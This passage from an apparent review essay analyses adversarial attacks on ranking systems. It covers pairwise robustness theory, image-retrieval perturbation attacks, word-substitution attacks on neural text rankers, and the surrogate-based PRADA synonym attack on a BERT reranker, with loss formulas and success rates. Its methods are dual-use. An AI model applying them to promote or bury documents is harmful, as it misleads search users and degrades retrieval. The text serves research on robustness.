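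The formula also explains one of the bounds. Goren and colleagues show that, for a linear ranker, the change that swaps two documents need never be noticeably longer than the distance between them, since an author can always copy the rival's features and add a little. In the example, that distance is 1.12, more than five times the 0.2 needed. Imitating the winner, as the students did, works without any knowledge of the weights, but someone who knows them can make a much smaller change.

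The value 0.2 is the same as for the spam classifier because a ranker that compares two documents is a classifier of pairs, with the labels "first document wins" and "second document wins". The classifier definition therefore carries over to rankings when it is applied to pairs of documents instead of single documents. Goren and colleagues make the same connection, and RankSVM, one of the rankers they tested, learns by classifying pairs.

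Ranking still differs from ordinary classification in that a document's safety also depends on its competitors, whereas an e-mail's distance from the spam boundary depends only on the e-mail and the filter. Suppose 11 documents have scores spaced evenly from 0 to 10. If the ranker's weight vector has length 5, a document can overtake its neighbour with a change of 0.2. With 1,001 documents in the same range, the gaps shrink to 0.01 and a change of 0.002 is enough, even though the ranker is the same. A robustness figure for a ranker therefore means little without a description of the candidate lists.

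### Stability and the "all else equal" clause

Pairwise robustness describes the worst case for each pair. To compare how rankers react to the same edit, Goren and colleagues introduced a second property, stability. A ranker is stable at level K if a change of length ‖v‖ never moves a score by more than K‖v‖:

|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ K‖v‖

A lower K means a more stable ranker. For a linear ranker, K is at most ‖w‖, again by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With weights (3, 4), ‖w‖ is 5, so an input change of length 0.1 can change a score by at most 0.5.

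This led them to regularization, a standard part of training that penalises large weights so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns in the training data. Stronger regularization gives a smaller ‖w‖ and so a more stable ranker, whose scores move less. They argue that documents should then swap places less often, and conclude that, all else equal, stronger regularization makes a linear ranker's rankings more robust.

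In the example above, halving both weights to (1.5, 2) reduces the weight vector's length to 2.5, which makes the ranker twice as stable by the definition. But the scores also halve, to 5 and 4.5, so the gap is 0.5 and the smallest change that swaps the two items is 0.5/2.5, which is again 0.2. The two rankers order every possible list in the same way, before and after any edit, so rescaling the weights does not improve robustness. The argument therefore depends on the clause "all else equal", and specifically on the score gap staying equal.

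Smaller weights can make the ranking more robust, but only if the weights change direction as well as length. For example, weights of (2, 2) give the two documents scores of 6 and 5. The gap is still 1, but the weight vector's length is only 2.83, so the change needed to swap the documents grows to 0.35.

The training formula of RankSVM, a linear ranker, shows when to expect which case. It learns from pairs of documents in which one is more relevant than the other. Let z be the features of the more relevant document minus those of the other, so that w·z is the score gap. Training minimises

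(λ/2)‖w‖² + the average over all pairs of max(0, 1 − w·z)

The second term penalizes every pair whose gap is below 1, and λ sets the strength of the regularization. If λ is so large that no gap reaches 1, the best weights are w = z̄/λ, where z̄ is the average of z over the training pairs. Doubling λ from there halves the weights without changing any ranking. At smaller values of λ, stronger regularization can also change the direction of the weights, which end up pointing along z̄. This direction gives the largest average gap for a given weight length, counting wrongly ordered pairs as negative. There is therefore some reason to expect a real gain from stronger regularization up to a point, at least on the training data, but none beyond it.

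Goren and colleagues also proposed a more general variance conjecture, which states that lower variance makes rankings more robust for rankers of any design. A learned ranker's variance is how much its scores would differ if it were trained on another sample of data. Regularization reduces this variance. The conjecture needs the same qualification, since halving all scores divides their variance by four without changing the ranking.

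### Testing the conjecture on the students' documents

To test these claims, Goren and colleagues reranked the competition documents with their own models. They trained RankSVM and LambdaMART on ClueWeb09, using 200 queries and 26 features, because the students' collection was too small to learn from. For each query, they ranked the documents from one round, then the same students' documents from the next round, and compared the two rankings. They averaged the results over all pairs of consecutive rounds and the 31 queries.

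They used three measures of the difference between two lists:

- Kendall's tau distance is the share of document pairs whose order differs, from 0 for identical lists to 1 for reversed ones.
- Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the first document of each list, then the first two, the first three and so on, and gives less weight to each further step. It is a similarity, so higher values mean more robust rankings.
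- Top change is 1 if the first document differs and 0 if it doesn't.

In the rice example, E's jump from fifth to second place reverses three of the ten pairs, so the tau distance is 0.3. The top change is 0 because the first result stays the same. RBO is 0.82 with the weighting that Goren and colleagues chose, assuming the lists are identical beyond the fifth position. If A and B had swapped places instead, the tau distance would be 0.1, but the top change would be 1 and RBO would fall to 0.70. Which change is worse depends on whether users read past the first result, and assumptions about this also affect later measures of attack success.

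The researchers also tried versions of the tau distance and top change that weight each swap by 1/(1 + δ), where δ measures how much the two documents have changed. Swaps after larger edits therefore count less, with a weight of 0.83 when δ is 0.2 and 0.20 when δ is 4. In one version, δ is the length of the difference between the two edits. This fits the theory for linear rankers, in which two identical edits raise both scores equally and cancel out.

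For RankSVM, they varied the strength of regularization and correlated the resulting ‖w‖ with each measure. For LambdaMART, they varied the number of trees and leaves, since more of either means weaker regularization. The table gives the Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

| Measure | RankSVM, with weight length | LambdaMART, with number of trees and leaves |
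|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau distance | 0.889 | 0.674 |
| Rank-biased overlap | −0.841 | −0.615 |
| Top change | 0.567 | 0.525 |

All of these are in the predicted direction and statistically significant. The objection about rescaling does not apply to them, because halving all the scores changes none of the three measures. The RankSVM result must therefore come from changes in the direction of the weights. This is evidence that regularization has a real effect, which the formal argument alone did not establish.

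The RankSVM figures, however, cover only 71 of the 189 versions that Goren and colleagues trained. They left out those with a weight length of 15 or more because their settings had produced too many models just above that value. The effect has the same direction when all the models are included, but its strength depends a good deal on which ones are counted. With all of them, the Pearson correlation for the tau distance falls only to 0.806, but the Spearman correlation, which measures only whether one quantity tends to rise with the other, is no more than 0.33.

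In a direct comparison, the linear ranker, RankSVM, was more stable than LambdaMART. Between consecutive rounds, RankSVM reversed 26% of document pairs and changed the top document 40% of the time, compared with 34% and 60% for LambdaMART. RankSVM's NDCG on these documents was also slightly higher, at 0.854 against 0.837, but not significantly so. Goren and colleagues read the comparison as support for the variance conjecture, since a linear model generally has lower variance than a large set of trees. However, the students had spent eight rounds editing their texts to rank highly under a ranker based on LambdaMART, so their edits may have been more effective against a LambdaMART model than a RankSVM one. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second competition with RankSVM as the ranker.

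### What the competition data can support

Goren and colleagues measured how rankings reacted to edits that students happened to make, not the worst case that the definitions describe. They did not report the pairwise robustness of any ranker, although for RankSVM it takes only a simple division to calculate. A classifier test searches for the most damaging change within a limit, whereas the students had no limit apart from the length of the text and no access to the ranker's weights. The results therefore describe robustness to fairly motivated amateurs, and a skilled attacker could do more damage with smaller edits.

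The measures also count every change of order as a failure, even though a good ranker should move a text up when a student turns it from poor to helpful. Goren and colleagues justify their approach with the cluster hypothesis, an old assumption in information retrieval that similar documents tend to be relevant to the same queries. They infer that a small edit should not change the ranking much, and they left the effect of edits on relevance to future work. The share of relevant texts fell during the competition, so some texts probably moved up when they shouldn't have, but the measures can't identify which ones.

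Robustness can also conflict with quality. A ranker that returns the same list whatever the documents contain would be perfectly robust but useless. On the students' texts, stronger regularization was associated with better rankings, but 1,113 of the 1,279 documents were relevant, which makes a good score easy to get. On ClueWeb09, where most documents are not relevant, RankSVM's quality rose with the weight length up to about 5 and then fell, so very strong regularization reduced quality. Kurland and Tennenholtz still listed the balance between effectiveness and robustness as an open problem in 2022.

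The competition was also much smaller in scale than a web search, with only five or six short texts per query. Kurland and Tennenholtz report that the organisers had to raise the rewards partway through because the students were changing their texts too little. They also cite a study by Vasilisky and colleagues, which found that highly ranked documents for the same query grew more alike over time in older snapshots of ClueWeb09. That matches the imitation among the students, though Vasilisky and colleagues note that the rankings may not have been the cause. By 2024, Nachimovsky and Raiber knew of only two public datasets from such competitions, both limited to a single query per document and to feature-based rankers. Language models may make larger competitions feasible by writing the documents. *RLRF* (2025) trains them to do this, using rewards based on a ranker's feedback.

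### A missing definition as an explanation of the gap

The failure of pointwise robustness may be one reason rankers had so few adversarial tests. Most rankers process one document at a time, so it was natural to start by applying the classifier definition to document scores. A researcher who did this would have found that every linear ranker has zero robustness, and might well have not pursued the question further.

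The lack of a definition is a weak explanation for the whole gap. Defining robustness for rankings only required moving from single documents to pairs, and learning methods such as RankSVM had already treated ranking as the classification of pairs for years. Lam and Riedl had recognised in 2004 that a change of score matters only if it affects what users see. Researchers who wanted to attack rankers could have found a workable definition long before 2018. The gap also did not close quickly once definitions existed. Four years later, Kurland and Tennenholtz were aware of very little work on neural rankers under attack, and they blamed the difficulty of evaluation more than any lack of theory. Both had helped to write the definitions, so they had no obvious reason to play down their importance.

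The explanation is more convincing if it is limited to text, because the definitions of 2018 cover changes to a feature vector and not to the words an author edits. One added sentence can alter the frequency of the query words, the length of the text and the variety of its vocabulary all at once, so the ideal change of (0.12, 0.16) may not correspond to any text that a person could write. The length of a change also depends on the units, since recording a feature as a percentage instead of a fraction makes the same edit a hundred times longer in that feature. In 2018 nobody had a limit on document edits equivalent to the cap on pixel changes used for images. The formula g/‖w‖ gives a guarantee for a linear ranker with known features, but it does not apply directly to neural rankers, which read the words themselves and for which researchers obtained guarantees only later.

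## The first attacks on image and text rankers, 2019–2020

Researchers attacked neural image rankers before neural text rankers. In December 2018, *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues) claimed the first attack on an image retrieval system. Raval and Verma attacked three neural text rankers in August 2020. Attacks on text rankers may have come later partly because, until 2019, it was unclear whether neural models ranked documents any better than well-tuned older methods.

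### Attacks on image search

In image search, the query is often a picture. A neural network f converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates, and similar images should end up close together. The distance between a query q and a candidate c is

d(q, c) = ‖f(q) − f(c)‖

and the system lists the candidates from the smallest distance to the largest. These networks are of the same kind as those in image classifiers, and their inputs are the same continuous pixels. A tester can therefore cap the pixel changes at ε and follow the gradient, just as with a classifier.

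Li and colleagues wanted a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that works on almost any image. They gave four reasons why existing attacks on classifiers did not carry over directly to rankers.

- Retrieval datasets record which images are similar, so there is no boundary between labels to push an image across.
- Replacing only the top result does little damage, because evaluators score the whole list.
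- Retrieval systems accept images of many sizes, while a pattern made for a classifier has a fixed size.
- An outsider who attacks a retrieval system sees only a list of results, which gives much less guidance than a classifier's confidence values.

Apart from image size, these obstacles come from ranking and have nothing to do with the type of input.

Li and colleagues attacked NDCG itself. NDCG has no useful gradient because it changes only when two items swap places, so they weighted each pair of images by how much NDCG would change if the two swapped. In the earlier rice example, swapping A and B at the top changes NDCG by 0.24, while swapping D and E at the bottom changes it by 0.01, so the weighted attack concentrates on the top of the list. Adding the resulting pattern to query images cut two standard measures of retrieval quality by at least half and also disrupted the results of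 Google Images.

Two attacks published in 2019 also altered the query. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) presents query images that look nearly identical to the originals but retrieve dissimilar pictures. It describes image retrieval as an understudied target that is significantly harder to attack than classification. In *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) instead created images that look nothing like the intended query but retrieve the same or very similar results. The attacker here is a user protecting their privacy, who could search for a tower using what looks like a picture of a flower, without showing the tower to the search company.

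### Raising or lowering a chosen image

*Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, 2020) describes two attacks. The candidate attack changes a candidate image to raise or lower its rank, and the query attack changes the query to raise or lower the ranks of chosen candidates. A seller who wants to promote a product could use the candidate attack, since they can change the product's picture but usually can't change other people's queries.

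To raise a candidate c for a set of queries Q, the attacker looks for a perturbation r that solves

minimise Σ Rank(q, c + r) over all q in Q, with no pixel changing by more than ε

Rank(q, c) is the candidate's position, where 1 is the top. Like NDCG, it changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Zhou and colleagues therefore rewrote the aim as a set of inequalities. Candidate c comes first for query q if d(q, c) < d(q, x) for every other candidate x. They then added up the amounts by which these inequalities fail:

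L = Σ max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x)), summed over all queries q and candidates x

Suppose three rival images lie at distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 from a query, and the attacker's image is third at 0.6. It fails the first inequality by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, so L = 0.4. A perturbation that moves the image to 0.55 leaves it third but reduces L to 0.30, so the attacker can see that the change is in the right direction. Moving the image to 0.4 reduces L to 0.1 and puts it second. To lower an image's rank, the attacker reverses the subtraction and penalises every rival that is still farther from the query than the attacker's image.

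Each inequality compares two items, and Goren and colleagues had defined robustness in terms of such pairs two years earlier. Zhou and colleagues attacked all the pairs at once with the many-step gradient method of Madry and colleagues, a standard attack on classifiers. The method needed almost no changes once they had written the objective in terms of pairs.

The query attack uses the same loss but changes q, which shifts every distance. This can make the attack noticeable, for example if a search with a picture of a lamp returns toasters. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second term, weighted by ξ, to keep the original top five results in place. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), a longer version, keeps this design.

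### Results on three image collections

Zhou and colleagues report positions as percentages of the list's length, where 0% is the top and 100% the bottom. They tried to promote randomly chosen candidates, which start at 50% on average, and to demote candidates near the top. The table shows candidate attacks for a single query. They used MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Stanford Online Products (photographs from eBay). At ε = 0.01, each pixel can change by up to 1% of its range.

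| Collection | ε | Promotion, ordinary ranker | Promotion, defended ranker | Demotion, ordinary ranker | Demotion, defended ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 50 → 2.1% | 50 → 30.7% | 2.1 → 93.9% | 2.0 → 7.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 50 → 1.3% | 50 → 32.5% | 1.9 → 100.0% | 1.2 → 11.2% |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.01 | 50 → 0.0% | 50 → 7.5% | 1.9 → 99.7% | 2.0 → 66.4% |

On the eBay photographs, a 1% change was enough to move an image above or below nearly all the others. Promoting an image is harder when one perturbation has to work for many queries. The promoted MNIST image reached the top 2.1% of the ranking with one query, but only the top 17.9% with ten.

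The query attack was weaker, and its strength depended on ξ, the weight on the term that protects the other results. On MNIST with ε = 0.3 and without that term, the attack raised a candidate's rank from 50% to 0.2%, but the original top five fell to an average of 33.6%. With ξ = 1, the candidate reached 6.3% and the top five averaged 3.6%. With ξ = 10,000, the top five hardly moved, but the candidate reached only 37.9%.

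Zhou and colleagues first tried to defend the ranker with the adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, but the training loss diverged. They then trained it on images altered to move their embeddings as far as possible from their original positions. All four attacks have to move an embedding a long way, so a ranker that limits such movement should resist them all. On unaltered images, the defence reduced the share of queries with a correct first result from 99.1% to 98.3% on MNIST, from 88.8% to 79.6% on Fashion-MNIST and from 63.1% to 46.4% on the eBay photographs. It also gave little protection against larger changes to the eBay photographs. With ε = 0.06, the promoted image still reached the top 0.1% of the ranking.

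The percentages may overstate how useful promotion is to a seller. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so an average of 2.1% is around position 210, far below what a user would look at. Lam and Riedl raised the same objection in 2004 to counting changes in predicted ratings. The objection is weaker for the eBay photographs, although a position that rounds to 0.0% in a list of 60,000 images could still be anywhere in the first 30. The demotion results are easier to interpret, since an image that drops from the top 2% to the bottom of the list is clearly out of view.

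All these figures also come from white-box attacks. When Zhou and colleagues computed the perturbations on one MNIST network and used them against a larger one, promotion reached only 31.3%. Later black-box methods were more effective. *QAIR* (2021), which uses changes in the returned list to guide its search for a perturbation, fooled Bing Visual Search in 98% of attempts with an average of 33 queries.

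### Discrete text as an explanation of the delay

The dates of early attacks on neural models suggest that the discreteness of text is not the main reason rankers have been tested so little. Words, unlike pixels, cannot change by tiny amounts, which makes gradient methods awkward to use on text. Image rankers avoid this problem because they take pixels as input, yet researchers did not attack them soon after image classifiers.

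| | Classifiers | Rankers |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2013 | December 2018 |
| Text | 2016 | August 2020 |

The date for text classifiers in the table comes from the earlier of two attacks that Raval and Verma cite. For images, the first attack on rankers came about five years after the first on classifiers; for text, the gap was about four years. The first attack on text classifiers came about three years after the first on image classifiers, but for rankers that gap was less than two years. Researchers were also attacking neural text classifiers two years before Li and colleagues attacked an image ranker, even though images are more convenient to attack than text. The delay therefore has more to do with ranking than with text.

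Four dates are weak evidence, and an overlooked paper could change any of them. They also don't show whether the delay came from technical difficulties, such as the lack of a gradient for positions, or from lack of interest. Zhou and colleagues solved the gradient problem with a pairwise loss that developers already used to train image rankers, which suggests that the technical obstacle was not very hard to overcome. The discreteness of text may explain part of the further delay between 2018 and 2020, but text rankers had another problem in those years.

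### The dispute over early neural text rankers

Raval and Verma attacked three rankers: DRMM (2016), K-NRM (2017) and Duet (2017). All three represent words as embeddings, so a document about "cars" can match a query about "automobiles". DRMM is the closest to older methods and relies mostly on direct matches between query and document words. K-NRM relies more on similarity of meaning, and Duet combines the two approaches.

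Jimmy Lin, an information retrieval researcher, doubted that neural rankers were a real advance. In *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* (2018), he argued that researchers often compared them with older methods that they had not tuned properly. He carefully tuned one such method, which combined BM25, a keyword-matching formula, with RM3, which adds words from the first results to the query and searches again. He then compared its average precision (AP) on the 2004 Robust Track collection with the results in two recent neural papers, which he did not name. For each relevant document, AP takes the share of relevant documents from the top of the list down to that position, and then averages these shares. Lin's method scored 0.2973, compared with 0.2971 for the best neural model in one paper, and 0.2991, compared with 0.272 for the best neural result in the other.

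Lin accepted that neural rankers might do much better with large amounts of search and click data. But only search companies had such data, so academics could not reproduce the results. The same obstacle would affect adversarial tests, since researchers outside those companies could not build such rankers to attack.

For *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2019) collected 109 papers with results on the Robust Track collection from 2005 onwards and found no upward trend in scores. The best result dated from 2009. Of the 18 papers on neural methods, 12 reported a best score below untuned RM3's. Yang and colleagues then used five neural models to rerank the output of the tuned keyword method, which had an AP of 0.3033. DRMM raised AP to 0.3152, a statistically significant improvement. K-NRM reached 0.3036 and Duet 0.3051, but neither improvement was significant.

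Two of the three rankers that Raval and Verma later attacked had therefore shown no clear advantage over keyword search in this test. The test covered only one implementation of each model, and its 249 queries for training and testing may be too few for models that match by meaning. According to *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020), Yates and colleagues later reached the same finding with more models and completely different implementations.

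The dispute ended with BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on large amounts of text. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) gave the model a query and a passage together and trained it to estimate the probability that the passage was relevant. They used these probabilities to reorder 1,000 candidates from BM25. On MS MARCO, MRR over the first ten positions was 0.167 for BM25, 0.218 for K-NRM and 0.365 for the larger BERT model. *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT* (2019) reported that every entry added to the MS MARCO leaderboard between the paper's appearance in January 2019 and that October used BERT in some way. Lin withdrew his criticism in *The neural hype, justified!*, which he wrote a year after his first article, though the publisher dates it 2021.

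This history partly explains the gap for text. Before 2019, neural rankers barely improved on keyword search and few search engines were likely to adopt them, so researchers had little reason to study how an attacker might fool one. Image classifiers were a much more obvious target because neural networks already clearly outperformed older methods at classifying images.

However, non-neural models can be attacked too. Lowd and Meek attacked simple statistical spam filters in 2005, and ranking researchers could have done the same with BM25 or LambdaMART, both strong rankers. K-NRM also clearly beat untuned BM25 on MS MARCO, which was better evidence for neural models than the Robust Track provided. Researchers did not attack a strong target as soon as one appeared. Raval and Verma published 19 months after Nogueira and Cho and still attacked the older models.

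### Changing one, three or five words

Raval and Verma tried to push relevant documents down the list. They represented a document d as a sequence of word embeddings and looked for a change n that solves

minimise F(q, d + n) subject to ‖n‖₀ ≤ c

F is the ranker's score and ‖n‖₀ is the number of words that change, so c is the limit on changed words. They set c to 1, 3 or 5. This limit plays the role of ε in an image attack, but it restricts only how many words change, so a word could turn into one with a completely different meaning. Raval and Verma therefore tested three versions of the attack:

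- A1 uses the formula as it stands.
- A2 adds a penalty for the distance between each original word and its replacement.
- A3 applies this penalty only to words in the document that also occur in the query.

They searched for the changes with differential evolution, a method that needs no gradient and that other researchers had already used to fool image classifiers by changing a single pixel. Each candidate solution lists which words to change and by how much. The search starts with 500 random candidates and creates new ones from existing ones:

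new candidate = x_b + F′ · (x_c − x_d)

Here x_b, x_c and x_d are three randomly chosen candidates and F′ is a number between 0 and 2. For instance, if they point to words 12, 30 and 20 of the document and F′ is 0.5, the new candidate points to word 17. The search keeps the 500 candidates that best meet the objective and repeats this for up to 100 rounds.

Although the attack is black-box, it would be hard to carry out on a real search engine. With 500 candidates and 100 rounds, it may need about 50,000 scores for a single document. Search engines also show users ranked results rather than scores. The results of the attack are therefore better evidence of how fragile the rankers are than of what an outsider could do to a search service.

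Raval and Verma trained each ranker on 20,000 MS MARCO queries and tested it on 220 others. For each test query, they drew 5 relevant and 45 non-relevant documents at random and attacked only the relevant ones that the ranker had placed in the top five. A random baseline replaced randomly chosen words in the document with the words closest in meaning. The table gives the share of attacked documents that fell at least five places after one word changed, followed by the average number of non-relevant documents that overtook them when the attack could change one, three or five words.

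| Ranker | Fell five places, random baseline | Fell five places, A1 | Fell five places, A3 | Overtaken by, A1 (1, 3, 5 words) | Overtaken by, A3 (1, 3, 5 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMM | 0% | 11% | 4% | 0.9, 3.9, 6.8 | 0.4, 1.3, 2.1 |
| Duet | 0% | 87% | 81% | 8.1, 13.0, 14.6 | 7.2, 10.4, 12.1 |
| K-NRM | 1% | 89% | 89% | 11.5, 18.6, 21.4 | 11.1, 17.8, 20.3 |

Under K-NRM, changing one word pushed 89% of the attacked documents down at least five places. With five words changed, the average attacked document fell below nearly half of the 45 non-relevant documents. Changing one word cut the share of relevant documents in the top five by more than half for K-NRM and Duet, but by only about 5% for DRMM.

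A1 lowered every attacked document by at least one place, but a random synonym did the same for 50% to 67% of them, so the size of the fall matters. Random synonyms almost never moved a document by five places, while searching for the worst word often caused a large fall.

On WikiQA, a smaller collection of questions and short answers, DRMM was the easiest ranker to attack, although it had been the most robust on MS MARCO. By changing one word, A1 moved the target document down past an average of 2.4 non-relevant documents for DRMM, 2.2 for Duet and 1.6 for K-NRM. Raval and Verma suggest that longer MS MARCO passages give an attacker more words to choose from. This could explain why the overall effect was larger on MS MARCO, but not why the order of the rankers reversed.

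They also suggest that more accurate rankers are harder to attack. DRMM was the most accurate of the three on MS MARCO and the least accurate on WikiQA, but the rankers' average precision in the top five on WikiQA ranged only from 0.204 to 0.22, too little to support a general rule. Accuracy did not protect later models either. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) promoted up to 91% of target documents under a BERT reranker by adding a single word.

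Raval and Verma report five relevant documents per query, while Nogueira and Cho give an average of one for MS MARCO. Raval and Verma may have selected queries with more, but they do not say so. On WikiQA, 20% to 22% of the trained rankers' top five documents were relevant, only about twice the 10% expected from a random order of 5 relevant and 45 non-relevant documents. Either the rankers were poor, or many of the lists contained fewer than five relevant documents. The makeup of the lists affects how far the results apply to a real search engine, where the competing documents come from a first-stage retriever and are probably much closer to the query.

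### Correct and mistaken demotions

As with the students' edits, a ranker may be right to move an altered document. For example, if an attacker replaces "rice" with "pasta" in the food-safety page on cooked rice, the page should fall in the ranking. Raval and Verma's figures allow a partial check of how often this happened.

On MS MARCO, A1 changed words shared with the query in 65% of documents for DRMM, 11% for Duet and 2% for K-NRM. DRMM's high rate fits its heavy dependence on direct word matches, since removing a match is an easy way to lower its score. Many of DRMM's demotions may therefore have been correct.

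Comparing A1 with A3, which leaves query words unchanged, gives an idea of how much the attack depends on changing those words. Raval and Verma write that A3 performs similarly, but this is true only of Duet and K-NRM. For DRMM, the share of documents that fell five places dropped from 11% under A1 to 4% under A3, and with five changed words the average number of non-relevant documents that overtook the target dropped from 6.8 to 2.1. For K-NRM, the one-word result stayed at 89%, so the loss of query words cannot explain it.

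A3 still allows an attacker to destroy the answer, because any word outside the query can change without penalty. A passage saying that cooked rice keeps for "four days" answers the question, but the query need not contain "four" or "days". Replacing "four" with "forty" would make the passage dangerous, and the ranker should then demote it. Raval and Verma also report a similarity of about 0.97 between the original and altered texts after one change. This offers little reassurance, since a passage with one different word will almost always look similar overall, even if that word was the answer.

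A2 is the strictest version because it penalises every replacement that is far in meaning from the original word. With one word changed on MS MARCO, it pushed 0.3% of documents down five places under DRMM, 3% under Duet and 45% under K-NRM, so the evidence of a real weakness is strongest for K-NRM. The low figures for DRMM and Duet are harder to interpret because A2 adds the penalty to the ranker's score without adjusting for each ranker's scoring scale. If a ranker's scores vary little, the penalty can outweigh any gain from a lower score, and the search will then favour harmless synonyms even when more damaging ones exist.

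## Attacks on BERT rankers, 2021–2026

When Raval and Verma attacked their three older rankers, Google had already published BERT's parameters and MS MARCO supplied several hundred thousand training queries, so a university group could train a competitive reranker and attack it. Several groups did so from 2021. The first tests added random typos to queries. By 2026 researchers were using language models to write text to insert into documents, and their goal had changed from raising a document one place to getting it into the top ten results.

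### Eleven rankers under five tests

In August 2021, Wu and colleagues compared eleven rankers: two keyword formulas (BM25 and query likelihood), three models that learn from hand-designed features (Prank, RankSVM and LambdaMART), four early neural models (DSSM, DRMM, Conv-KNRM and Duet), and two built on BERT. One BERT model is a reranker of the kind Nogueira and Cho introduced. The other, ColBERT, saves time by processing the query and document separately before comparing their words.

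They turned their three meanings of robustness into five tests, which measured consistency across queries and performance on unfamiliar types of query, unfamiliar collections, altered queries and altered documents.

The BERT models were the most consistent. On MS MARCO, the BERT reranker placed no relevant document in the first ten positions for 43% of queries, compared with 38% for ColBERT and 56% for BM25. Both BERT models did much worse on a collection they had not been trained on. The BERT reranker's MRR over the first 100 positions on MS MARCO was 0.280 when Wu and colleagues trained it on MS MARCO, but 0.109 when they trained it on queries over government web pages. BM25 has only two settings to tune, and tuning them on the wrong collection lowered its MRR from 0.278 to 0.273.

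To alter each query, a program picked a random word and added, removed, replaced or swapped letters inside it, so "cooked rice" might become "coked rice". A second version made two such errors, and a third added, removed or replaced a whole word. The table gives the MRR of five of the rankers.

| Ranker | Original queries | One typing error | Two typing errors | One word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
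| BM25 | 0.261 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.192 |
| LambdaMART | 0.271 | 0.235 | 0.210 | 0.248 |
| DSSM | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| BERT reranker | 0.280 | 0.203 | 0.138 | 0.193 |
| ColBERT | 0.336 | 0.261 | 0.164 | 0.222 |

One typing error cut the BERT reranker's MRR by 28%, and two cut it by 51%. These losses were slightly larger than BM25's, which were 23% and 44%. Wu and colleagues suggest that BERT is vulnerable because it splits an unknown word into several fragments, each of which can introduce error. DSSM, which breaks every word into short letter sequences, lost less than 1%.

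DSSM is the most robust ranker in the study by percentage loss, but few people would want to use it, because the BERT reranker with two errors in the query still scored higher than DSSM with none. ColBERT with one error did about as well as BM25 with none. LambdaMART is a better choice than DSSM because it started above BM25 and was the best of all eleven rankers once a query had two errors or a changed word.

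Wu and colleagues call these edits attacks, but a program chose them at random instead of searching for the worst one. Raval and Verma had already shown that searching for the worst word does far more damage than choosing one at random. Changing a whole word can also change the query's meaning. If an edit removes "rice" from the rice query, the old relevance judgements no longer apply, and a ranker may be right to return different documents.

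Wu and colleagues reused the student competition texts as their altered documents and, like Goren and colleagues, compared each ranker's lists from one round to the next. BM25 changed its top document least often, followed by query likelihood. LambdaMART changed it most often, and the BERT reranker was in the less stable half of the rankers. BM25 also had the second-highest average precision on these documents, behind RankSVM.

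This result is weaker evidence of BM25's robustness than it seems. The competition's organisers penalised keyword stuffing, the edit to which keyword formulas are most vulnerable, so the students' texts contain little that would hurt BM25. The BERT reranker was also at a disadvantage because its training data covered only about 150 queries.

Wu and colleagues concluded that neural rankers were less robust than older methods on three of the five tests. Their evidence is strong for unfamiliar collections but much weaker for attacks, because the attack tests used only random errors and edits that students had made for a different ranker.

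### Synonym attacks with a surrogate ranker

Eight months later the same five researchers, joined by Maarten de Rijke, published a deliberate search for damaging edits. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, tried to promote a document by replacing some of its words with synonyms. They looked for a changed document d′ that satisfies

Rank(q, d′) < Rank(q, d) and sim(d, d′) ≥ ε

where sim is a program's estimate of how close two texts are in meaning. The limit on sim plays the part of the pixel cap in an image attack. The attacker sees the positions of the top 100 documents but no scores, which is closer to a real search engine than the setting Raval and Verma used.

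Without scores or parameters, an attacker can't calculate which words in a document matter most. PRADA therefore begins with a surrogate, a BERT model that learns to imitate the target ranker. The attacker sends the target a set of queries and records the list it returns for each one. The first document on the list counts as relevant and the other 99 as irrelevant, whatever a human assessor would think of them. Training then reduces

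max(0, 1 − s(top) + s(other))

where s is the surrogate's score. The loss reaches zero when the top document leads the others by at least 1. In the rice example, the target ranker wrongly puts page A, on storing dry rice, ahead of page B, which has the answer. If the surrogate gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.6, the loss is 0.6, so training pushes A further ahead. The surrogate learns the target's mistakes along with its good decisions, which suits an attacker.

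The copy was a good ranker. Its MRR over the first ten positions was 0.347 on MS MARCO's full documents, compared with 0.381 for the target, and 0.331 on the shorter passages, compared with 0.344. These scores don't measure how often the two models agree, since two rankers can have the same MRR and fail on different queries.

PRADA uses the surrogate's gradients to identify the 50 words that most influence a full document's rank, or 20 for a passage. It tries a synonym for each in turn and keeps the replacement only if the target ranker moves the document up. Twenty words is about a third of the average MS MARCO passage, which has 58, but PRADA rejected most replacements and changed far fewer words than that.

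Wu and colleagues attacked a BERT reranker. For 200 queries in each collection, they targeted nine documents per query, one from each block of ten ranks from 11 to 100. They compared PRADA with two techniques from the older spam literature. One repeats the query words in the middle of the document, and the other, called stitching, pastes in text from documents that rank higher.

| | PRADA | Repetition | Stitching |
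|---|---|---|---|
| Full documents that moved up | 96.7% | 93.1% | 70.9% |
| Passages that moved up | 91.4% | 99.5% | 59.9% |
| Words changed, full documents | 4.0% | 12.8% | 12.9% |
| Words changed, passages | 7.8% | 24.0% | 24.3% |

Repetition succeeded nearly as often as PRADA on full documents and more often on passages, where it almost never failed. A BERT reranker was therefore still vulnerable to one of the oldest forms of term spam. PRADA's main advantage is that its edits are harder to notice.

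All these percentages include any document that rose by at least one place, which is easy to achieve. Replacing the first 50 words of a full document with random words raised its rank 66% of the time. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, PRADA moved a page about Japan's government from position 60 to 35, and repetition moved it to 38. Few users would have seen the page in any of these positions.

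### What the surrogate contributed

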